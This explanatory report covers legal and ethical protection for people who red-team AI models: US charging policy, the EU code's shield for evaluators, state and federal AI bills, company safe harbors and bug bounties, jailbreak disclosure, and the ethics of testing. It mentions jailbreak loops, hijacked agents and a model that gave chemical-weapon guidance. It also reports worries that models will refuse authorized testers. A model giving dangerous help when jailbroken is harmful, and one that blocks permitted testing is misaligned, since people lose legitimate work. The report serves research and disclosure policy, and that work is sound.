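Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files, folders, user accounts or databases. The person must also have entered an area that was closed to them and known the facts that made the access unauthorized. The department will not bring such a case solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the general public. For example, it will not charge someone for creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites, which is very close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* planned.

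A bias auditor who breaks a chatbot's terms from an ordinary account is therefore unlikely to face federal charges, even though the work is not "security research". Much the same is true of the researcher in the jailbreak loop, because a content filter, though it is code, does not obviously divide the computer into areas as user accounts do. The policy does expressly allow charges against someone who has permission to use one account and gets into another person's.

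The department also takes a position on the effect of bans, which the courts have not settled. It will not argue that users lose authorization automatically by breaking the terms. But if the owner later revokes authorization expressly, for instance in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands, the department will treat any further access as unauthorized. An email that closes a researcher's account and forbids further use would probably count too, and the researcher would then have to rely on good faith.

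These limits on access do not apply to section 1030(a)(5)(A), the offence of sending a command to cause damage. Prosecutors should still consider good faith in such cases, but a tester who deliberately crashes a service will struggle to show that the test was designed to avoid harm.

### What the policy cannot do

The policy is guidance for federal prosecutors and expressly gives defendants no enforceable rights, so a researcher who is charged anyway cannot get the case dismissed by proving good faith. The protection is mostly procedural. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they go ahead against its written recommendation. In some cases they also need the Deputy Attorney General's approval.

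The policy also does not bind anyone outside the Justice Department. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it has no effect on civil claims, so a company can sue over research that the department would not prosecute. State prosecutors can apply their own laws, as Iowa's did when they charged the Coalfire testers with burglary. A British court can convict an American researcher who attacks a server in London.

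The Department of Justice can also change the policy without asking Congress, and a briefing on JD Supra warned that a new administration in particular might do so. The policy still appears to be in force. CyberScoop treated it as current in 2026 when reporting on HackerOne's new safe harbor for AI research. The department has moved its 2022 press release on the policy to an archive of material that may be outdated, but that does not withdraw the policy. Because Executive Order 14409 has made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors, testers should check the current manual before relying on the policy.

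### The European Union's promise to evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its chapter on the most advanced models, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, covers protection for testers in Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release.

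Developers that sign the chapter agree to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models. The access includes the models' written reasoning, where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers need not provide this access for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that already meets the Code's safety criteria. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which matters to researchers who have built private collections of attacks.

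The developer must not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. That appears to rule out both lawsuits and account bans, as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
2. They do not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
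3. They do not intentionally do anything with their access that significantly endangers public safety and security.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or other companies in the supply chain. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed beforehand does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

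These conditions are clearer than the American definition of good faith. The word "intentionally" protects an evaluator whose software accidentally slows a service or retrieves a stranger's message, provided they handle the data properly. The publication rule sets a date when researchers can publish, normally about six weeks after they report a problem, whether or not the developer has fixed it.

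The evaluators' work can also cover more than security, but it must help assess systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among these risks. A study of discrimination could therefore qualify if it concerned harm on that scale, but a comparison of how one shop's chatbot treats two groups of customers probably would not.

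### Whom the promise covers

The largest limit on the promise against retaliation is the word "evaluators". Measure 3.5 describes people whom the developer has selected from applicants and given access, and on the most natural reading, the promise covers only them. A researcher who runs the jailbreak loop from an ordinary paid account, without applying, is probably not protected. The developer also decides who meets its criteria, although it has to publish them.

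The chapter covers models, not the products that other companies build on them. If a developer accepts a researcher as an evaluator of its model, the insurer in the vendor scan has still made no promise about its own chatbot. Few developers have to comply with the chapter. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules on systemic risk.

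The signatories include most of the leading Western developers. The European Commission names 21 companies in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and Alibaba is not on the Commission's list. Researchers can download many of Meta's and Alibaba's models and test them privately, so they need this promise less for those models than for models available only through an account.

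### How the EU can enforce it

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, according to the Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which describes discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice".

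These powers enforce the AI Act, not the Code. A signatory that bans an evaluator for publishing an embarrassing result breaks its commitment and weakens its claim to comply with the Act. The Commission would still have to decide that the developer was failing to assess or reduce systemic risk, and one ban may not be enough evidence. A company that never signed the Code must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and those means need not include a promise to evaluators.

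An evaluator can complain to the AI Office, but Measure 3.5 has no procedure for recovering a closed account or claiming compensation. If a developer sued, the evaluator could cite the published promise in defence, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a commitment made to satisfy a regulator as binding between the developer and the evaluator. The promise is probably most useful before any dispute, because a developer that has accepted an evaluator under these terms will find it hard to call the agreed testing unauthorized.

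### State laws on advanced AI

American states have concentrated on the duties of developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Most of the bills require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced model.

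The review is about people who use a model to test other systems, which is different from attacking the model itself. This distinction often disappears in automated red-teaming, where a commercial model may write the attacks. If that model refuses, the red-teaming loop has nothing to generate attacks, even if the target's owner has fully authorized the test in writing.

The bills define the danger in two main ways. Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506, neither of which is law, cover cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model, with no exception for authorized tests. California's law and several similar measures cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An automated scanner left running overnight with the owner's permission might fit that description, but no ordinary penetration test comes close to causing the harm that either group requires.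 The California group requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the Michigan and Illinois bills require more than 100 casualties or the same financial damage.

### Connecticut's definition

Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording as a model for other states because it makes authorization part of the definition of a cyberattack. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a cyberattack as accessing a computer, a network or its information "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and also impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A test that stays within the scope of valid permission is therefore not a cyberattack. Neither is an intrusion that only copies data, because copying doesn't impair integrity or availability.

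In Connecticut, the definition applies only within section 2 of the act, which took effect on October 1, 2026 and bars AI developers from punishing employees who report dangers. The section also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027, but it does not require anyone to prevent cyberattacks. Disclose.io describes the definition as keeping authorized tests out of a category of risk that developers must plan for. Section 2 contains no such planning duty, so the definition has much less effect than that description suggests.

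States that copy the wording should also consider the phrase "in a manner". In *Van Buren*, the government wanted the CFAA to cover people who used permitted access in a forbidden manner, and the Supreme Court refused. Connecticut's phrase could bring that idea back. A tester who had permission to attack a system but damaged data by using an excluded method might meet the definition.

### Whether safety laws make models refuse testers

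Disclose.io's main concern is that the laws will make AI models more likely to refuse legitimate testers. A developer that must plan for cyberattacks has a reason to block anything that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission. Disclose.io thinks the casualty threshold does little to ease this concern, because a developer cannot tell from a single request whether it will lead to a disaster, and so restricts the model capabilities that could in theory cause one. Disclose.io calls this an inference, not something the laws require.

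California's law gives the inference some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that every large developer there must publish a safety framework and is legally bound by the commitments in it. A developer that commits to blocking help with cyberattacks would take a legal risk by making informal exceptions for testers.

But the developer writes its own framework, so it could include an exception for testers who prove their identity and permission. Disclose.io also acknowledges that AI companies refused requests for help with hacking before states drafted these bills. The companies already had strong reasons to refuse, including bad publicity and harm to victims, and the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 gave them more. Disclose.io does not show that refusals rose after any of these laws passed. Even if they had, it would be hard to tell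 whether the law or more capable models caused the rise, since developers usually offer the same model in every state.

The laws therefore probably give developers slightly more reason to refuse requests in states that impose a duty to manage cyberattack risk, but in Connecticut they seem to add almost none. A safe harbor for testers would not fully solve the problem, because a developer could still refuse a request if it doubted that the requester had permission. The developer would also need a reliable way to check.

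### Federal proposals

The leading federal bills also rely on official or contracted evaluators. On November 19, 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and government oversight. Representative Celeste Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The announcement does not mention protection for researchers who test a model without an appointment from the government or the developer.

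By December 4, the sponsors had produced a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own safe harbor. An earlier analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation describes the FRONTIER Act as relying on licensed verification organizations and on auditors whom developers bring in.

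Auditors of this kind already have permission through their contracts or the regulator's powers, so they have little need for a rule that excuses good-faith testing without permission. The researcher with a paid account does need such a rule. Published summaries of the three bills do not describe one, though a narrower clause could appear in the bills' text before Congress votes.

Safety groups have not made a safe harbor for outside researchers a priority either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations sent Senate leaders a list of minimum demands that included binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but no safe harbor. The Federation of American Scientists had earlier proposed that Congress include a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms in a broader bill on giving researchers access to online platforms.

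## Safe harbors offered by companies

Congress has not passed a safe harbor for AI research, so someone testing a commercial model from an ordinary account depends mostly on what the developer has promised. A legal safe harbor protects researchers who follow the company's rules from legal action, and a technical safe harbor protects their accounts from being closed or restricted. Many companies offer legal safe harbors for security research, but technical safe harbors are much rarer.

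In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two safe harbors to good-faith researchers: a legal one, which protects them from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. Both would cover testing for security flaws and for any behavior the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous instructions.

### Bans and deterrence in 2024

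The researchers compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. At the time, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing a penalty, and only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation for a penalty. Meta and Anthropic had legal safe harbors but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere was unusual in allowing deliberate attacks on its models, as long as the tester reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

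The best-documented bans are those of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the proposal. He found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from returning. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity.

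Their evidence that fear of bans deterred research is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what others did without being punished, then did the same. Some chose milder tests, such as attacks that produced text instead of disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programs.

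The paper acknowledges that its sample left out people who had given up on such research altogether, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. But the people interviewed had reason to want a safe harbor, and the paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. It establishes that companies banned some researchers and that other researchers changed their plans, but not how much research was lost.

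### What each side would promise

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws. It would bring no copyright claim for bypassing technical protections, and it would waive any of its terms that prohibit the research. If someone else took the researcher to court, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

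Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would also have to offer an access program with independent review, hear appeals and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly banned.

In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or spoiling it for other users. If a flaw exposed someone else's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of the data.

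Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Under the legal safe harbor, good faith can be judged after the research is over, and a researcher who broke the rules would lose the protection. A court could decide a disputed case. The technical safe harbor is harder to design because a ban takes effect immediately, often while a test is still running.

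### Independent review and appeals

One solution is for a university or nonprofit, rather than the company, to approve researchers in advance. The institution would give them access through its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. The company could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data.

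A company could still defeat the purpose by accepting only friendly institutions, so Longpre and colleagues wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing and data with researchers, to help choose partners.

The other solution is to review bans afterwards. The proposal sketches a procedure that starts before the test:

1. The researcher registers the project, giving names, affiliations, the API key, a timeline and any forbidden topics the test will touch.
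2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they may suspend the account.
3. If they find one, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts match the registered topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If they still have concerns, they may suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's supervisor or institution.
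5. The researcher may appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who follows published criteria and a fixed timetable, such as 30 days.

Registration would be especially useful for automated tests, since thousands of hostile prompts from one account are easy to mistake for a real attack. Appealing a suspension is less useful. If the company takes a month to restore the account, it may have changed the model in the meantime, and the researcher would have to start again.

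The procedure would also fail some of the people it is meant to help. Southen tested Midjourney as an artist and might have had no institution to register with. The proposal's list of acceptable institutions would include nonprofits with a record of trusted research, but that would still leave out people who work alone.

### One flaw in many models

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits and bans still have to decide where to report a flaw. Longpre and more than 30 other researchers addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Longpre described the situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" and said that some people posted their jailbreaks on social media, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

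The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should use a standard report form and follow common rules of good faith. AI companies should open disclosure programs that accept reports of more than security flaws and give outsiders permission to look for flaws. Researchers, companies and public bodies should build a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns.

The last recommendation follows from the fact that similar AI systems often share flaws, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains. A report to one developer may leave the others exposed. A standard form at least lets every developer receive the same facts about the flaw and the system in which the researcher found it.

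In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say they first studied 12 existing reporting systems, which collected different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. Warning a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI collects six pieces of information, with up to 30 fields for those who want to give more detail, then suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. It does not accept sexual images of children and directs users to the authorities instead.

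FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. It delivers reports directly to only a few organizations that have agreed to receive them, and for the rest it produces a file that the researcher can send. No developer has to act on the reports it receives.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse with more authority. It would check jailbreaks, grade their severity, tell every affected developer at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy for repairs. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both worked on jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so they know the problem well but would benefit from the change.

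### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, introduced in January 2026, comes closest to a standard legal safe harbor for AI. Organizations on HackerOne's platform adopt the short text as their own promise, so "we" in the statement means the adopting organization, not HackerOne.

The first clause treats good-faith AI research as authorized activity. This is stronger than a promise not to sue, because under both the CFAA and Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whether access is a crime depends on whether it was authorized.

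Under the next clause, the promise covers research only if it is on an AI system that the organization owns or controls and the researcher reports it "while this program is active". Someone who tests in June and reports in August is not covered if the program closed in July. A researcher who finds nothing should probably send a short report anyway, since unreported research is not clearly covered.

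Three promises follow:

- The organization exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it. A ban on jailbreaking is an obvious example.
- It will not take legal action against the researcher or report them, even if they bypass the technology that protects the system. That should cover both copyright claims and claims that getting past a safety filter is hacking.
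- If someone else takes legal action, the organization will make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and it has the information. It does not offer to pay the researcher's legal costs.

The statement adapts the Justice Department's definition of good faith. It drops the requirement that testing be the researcher's sole purpose, and it covers any "unintended outcome" as well as flaws and vulnerabilities, so it includes audits for racial bias. It is narrower in that the researcher must use the findings primarily to make that AI system or its users safer, whereas the federal definition also accepts a benefit to similar systems. A researcher studying jailbreaks in general should still be able to qualify by giving the developer enough detail to fix the ones they find.

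The statement gives examples of conduct that may be in bad faith: withholding findings until someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. It lists "training" under copying, so a tester who plans to train an attack generator on the target's answers should ask first, even though an attack generator seldom competes with a chatbot.

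The organization says it cannot authorize research on other companies' systems, and it asks researchers to check with it before doing anything the policy does not address.

The statement does not name anyone to judge good faith. In separate guidance, HackerOne advises organizations not to decide this alone. The organization and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to the usual practices of security research. The guidance also rules out withdrawing protection retroactively. But it provides no arbitrator, so if the two sides still disagree, only a court can settle it.

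The statement also has no clause on account bans, so in Longpre's terms it offers a legal safe harbor but not a technical one. A researcher whose account is closed for jailbreaking has a good argument that the company is enforcing a rule it has waived. But the company has not promised an appeal or the return of the account, and its automated monitoring may not detect that the research is protected.

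Whether the statement protects the jailbreak loop depends on the program's scope. Sending thousands of prompts to measure a failure rate is "evaluation" under the definition, and the statement does not limit automation, though very heavy traffic would be hard to reconcile with avoiding harm. But a developer can adopt the statement and leave its main model out of scope. If the model is in scope but the program rejects jailbreak reports, the statement does not make clear which rule prevails, so the researcher should get a written answer before starting.

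### Who has adopted it

HackerOne does not appear to have published a count of adopters. Its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026), lists customers including Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence, but does not identify any of them as adopters. Programs that adopt the statement display a badge, so researchers can check individual programs.

In May 2026, 171 of 590 HackerOne programs (29%) had the company's older safe harbor for security research, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). This is the nearest available figure for adoption of the AI version. Fewer programs have probably adopted that version, because it is newer and they have to switch it on.

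Anthropic had apparently not adopted the AI safe harbor as of May. The record of its bug bounty policy dated May 7 has a blank field for it. On the same day, Anthropic closed an older disclosure program, whose record lists the security safe harbor as active (Anthropic, 2026). Yet that program's policy gave the company "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith, which HackerOne advises against. A program's terms can therefore contradict the safe harbor shown on its record, so researchers need to read both.

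### What the main developers offer now

The table compares five developers. Entries marked 2024 come from Longpre and colleagues' survey and may have changed.

| Developer | Security flaws | Jailbreaks | Other harms | Account protection | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid program | Private campaigns on particular dangers, by application | Paid program for hijacked agents and some other direct harms | Appeals process (2024); no promise against bans in the safety program's announcement | No specific rule in that announcement |
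| Anthropic | Paid program with a legal safe harbor | Open program for hacking help from Claude Fable 5; closed program for weapons; email for the rest | By email | No promise against bans in the bounty policy | No tools that generate heavy traffic; testers must confirm findings |
| Google | Paid program | Feedback buttons in the product | Feedback buttons or a legal complaint form | No safe harbor (2024) | Forbidden where a site's machine-readable instructions exclude it |
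| Meta | Paid program; safe harbor at Meta's sole discretion (2024) | Outside its disclosure program | Outside its disclosure program, except leaks of Llama 2's training data (2024) | No account needed for downloaded models, but Meta can end the license | No limit on a downloaded model |
| IBM | Legal safe harbor | Paid program for its Granite models | Not covered by the safe harbor | Waives conflicting terms, but makes no promise about accounts | No overloading; testers must stop once they confirm a flaw |

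Security researchers clearly have the best protection. Companies take jailbreak reports through various channels, with the most restrictive reserved for the most dangerous jailbreaks. To report a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, a researcher must apply to OpenAI's bio bug bounty and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic has a similar program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that its participants may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

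Anthropic treats jailbreaks for hacking differently from jailbreaks for weapons. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, reportedly over a hacking jailbreak, Anthropic opened a program that accepts reports from anyone without a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. The program pays nothing and covers only that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since weapons are at least as dangerous as hacking. Another possible reason is that a company can block one hacking technique fairly quickly, while weapon-making instructions remain useful to a terrorist long after the jailbreak that produced them stops working. That reason justifies keeping the instructions secret, but not concealing that the flaw exists.

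At other companies, a report may get no substantive response. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, tells researchers to email problems with its models to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Slow repairs are still a poor reason not to have an inbox, because a feedback button gives researchers no place to explain how an attack works.

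Account protection has improved least since 2024. OpenAI pays for reports of ways to evade its account bans, but this does not mean a banned researcher may return. Anthropic asks testers to use a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne name in every request. It could use these details in its monitoring to tell registered testers from attackers, as the 2024 proposal intended, but its policy does not promise to do so. The European code's ban on retaliation does not cover most people with an ordinary account.

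IBM (2025) requires testers to stop once they have established that a vulnerability exists. This makes sense for a database flaw, which one successful attack can prove. But measuring how often a model fails takes repeated attacks, so the policy rules out automated measurement without mentioning it. IBM's Granite bounty, by contrast, offers up to $100,000 in total for jailbreaks of models with their safeguards switched on.

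### Cover for bad actors

A company may worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which the company can check afterwards. Someone who steals data or never reports what they found would not qualify.

This answer works well for the legal safe harbor, because the company gives up only its right to sue people who reported a problem and took care to avoid harm, and it seldom has much to gain from suing them. It works less well for the technical safe harbor. If a developer leaves an account open while its user extracts instructions for making nerve gas, the user will still have those instructions even if he is later found to have acted in bad faith.

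The 2024 proposal deals with this by checking institutions in advance. But it also endorses the principle that a safe harbor should depend on how people behave and not on who they are, which conflicts with advance checks. A developer could reduce the conflict by requiring vetting only for more dangerous tests. Anyone could register to test for bias or rude language without risking a ban, but only people vetted by the developer or an independent body could test for weapon-making instructions. The developer could also keep blocking dangerous answers without counting a registered tester's attempts toward a ban.

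### The rights of users and hosts

A company can waive only its own rights. If the insurer in the vendor scan adopted HackerOne's statement, the developer and the cloud host could still object, and so could a policyholder whose claim appeared in a leaked conversation.

Standard wording can solve part of this problem. If the insurer, the developer and the host all adopted the same statement, a tester could follow one set of rules for the whole system. This is difficult when each company writes its own policy, since one may allow publication after 90 days and another only with written consent.

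Company promises, even in combination, are not enough when research affects users. IBM's promise not to treat qualifying research as a data breach may reassure a researcher, but privacy law, not IBM, determines whether IBM must notify the people affected. In the planted-page test, a safe harbor from an agent's developer would not bind a user whose agent did something harmful.

### Prosecutors

A company's promise does not bind a prosecutor, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor covers only civil claims. In practice, it may also help researchers facing criminal charges. To convict someone of unauthorized access, a prosecutor has to prove that the access was unauthorized, which is very difficult if the company published a statement authorizing the research and the researcher followed its rules. In Britain, the statement would also be strong evidence that the researcher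 believed the owner had consented.

The exact wording of a safe harbor matters. GitHub extends its authorization beyond the CFAA to copyright law and California's computer-access law. It also promises not to notify the police about accidental violations of its policy. Anthropic promises only that it will not pursue legal action. A court might infer permission from Anthropic's invitation to test its systems, but a researcher would be safer with express authorization.

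A company's permission cannot legalize an act that is a crime with or without its consent, such as generating sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for tests involving illegal content, which may require new legislation.

### Terms written by the company under test

A safe harbor gives a developer some control over its critics. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its bounty policy forbids disclosure until the company gives written confirmation, for which it sets no deadline. IBM allows itself a "reasonable" time to fix a flaw and decides what counts as reasonable. Developers also usually grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they keep private, even though a low grade makes their models look safer.

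If Anthropic changes its bounty policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already reported. Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The company has published a framework for grading hacking jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose further limits that developers could adopt without new laws. Nondisclosure agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could always warn governments and other affected developers. An independent expert would hear appeals about severity, and a developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and have to count the case in published statistics.

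Developers can fairly object that a fixed deadline might force the release of details about a jailbreak they have not managed to fix. That risk justifies withholding the working prompts, but researchers could still report that the safeguards failed. Developers that signed the European code could also give researchers they did not choose permission to publish after the code's usual 30 business days.

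## Whether testing without permission can be ethical

A test can be lawful and still be wrong. Suppose a researcher with a genuine account runs a jailbreak loop against a small charity's crisis chatbot on a busy night, and replies slow down for people in distress. The CFAA probably does not apply, because the researcher was allowed to use the service and meant no damage, but the researcher still should not have run the test. Conversely, Daniel Cuthbert broke British law by adding nine characters to a charity appeal's web address, but many people would forgive a donor for checking whether the appeal was a fraud.

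The main ethical framework for computer-security research is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which a working group wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It tells researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply and to design their work to respect them. It says that if a law goes against the public interest, researchers who break it should have an ethical justification and be prepared to accept the consequences. It also warns that researchers who rely on the law alone can miss harms the law does not yet address.

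### The public-interest argument

The argument for testing without the owner's consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system affects many people who cannot inspect it.
2. If testers always needed the owner's consent, the owner could veto criticism.
3. Researchers can run some tests without serious harm.
4. Testers therefore do not always need the owner's consent.

The civil-liberties group ACLU and the Knight Institute made the first two points about online platforms when they supported Perplexity against Amazon. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) compares automated research with older civil-rights testing, in which people posed as tenants or job applicants to detect discrimination. Such tests would rarely catch a landlord who had to approve them first.

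An owner can object to the first premise on the grounds that it already tests its own system and hires outside evaluators, who may see more than any stranger could. But the owner usually decides which results to publish. The ACLU gives the example of a Meta report that named an obscure website as the source of Facebook's most viewed page. The New York Times found that an earlier version had named a news story about a death allegedly linked to a COVID-19 vaccine. Ordinary users cannot make up for what owners leave out, because some faults appear only when different users' results are compared. A job applicant who gets one answer from a hiring chatbot cannot tell whether someone of another race would have got a better one.

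"Veto" may also be too strong a word. Owners refuse tests for reasons unrelated to criticism, such as cost or other customers' privacy, and a researcher whom one company turns away can still study downloadable models or interview users. However, these alternatives don't show how that company's own chatbot behaves. Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal of the same name, complained that companies gave explicit permission only through selective access programs. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason to select no one. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters showed that advertisers on Facebook could easily exclude ethnic groups, and after nearly three years of scrutiny the US housing department sued the company. A refusal should therefore carry a lot of weight if it protects users, but little if it only protects the owner's reputation.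 Asking for the reason is an easy way to find out which it is, though the owner may not answer honestly.

The third premise is the hardest to establish in advance. In *Where Are the Red Lines?*, a study of automated scans of web servers, Hantke, Roth and colleagues warn that servers react unpredictably to scans, which can crash them, leak information, or cause their operators extra work and anxiety. *The Menlo Report* argues, however, that research need not be free of all risk, and that reviewers should compare its risks with those people already face in everyday computer use. That standard is reasonable but easy to abuse. Attackers constantly send hostile prompts to popular chatbots, so a tester could describe almost any load as a small addition. The comparison also does little to justify testing a company's internal system, which few attackers ever reach.

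A test can also wrong people without causing them any loss. The ethics guidelines for USENIX's 2025 security conference distinguish tangible harms from violations of rights, such as the right to privacy. McKinsey's staff may have lost nothing when CodeWall's agent gained access to a database of their messages, but they could reasonably claim that no stranger should be able to read those messages.

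### Whose consent is missing

Even if all three premises hold, the argument removes only the need for the owner's consent. *The Menlo Report* takes three of its principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioral research, and adds a fourth on law and public interest. The last column applies all four to AI testing.

| Principle | What it requires | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
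| Respect for persons | Informed consent, and respect for people who are not the target but feel the effects | Consider the chatbot's other users as well as its owner |
| Beneficence | A systematic effort to reduce probable harm and increase probable benefit | Ask what the last thousand prompts add |
| Justice | A fair choice of subjects and a fair division of burdens | Do not pick a small company because it is less likely to sue |
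| Respect for law and public interest | Legal checks, openness about methods and results, and accountability | Keep logs and work under a real name |

It is difficult to ask for consent from users whose data a test might expose, because nobody knows beforehand whose data it will be. *The Menlo Report* suggests that a service provider can sometimes consent on its customers' behalf. A tester who lacks the owner's permission therefore also lacks the nearest substitute for the users' consent. The safest solution is to design the test so that it cannot reach real users' data.

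American ethics boards can waive consent for a study if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the researchers tell participants about the study afterwards where appropriate. An independent researcher has no board to grant a waiver, but can still apply these criteria.

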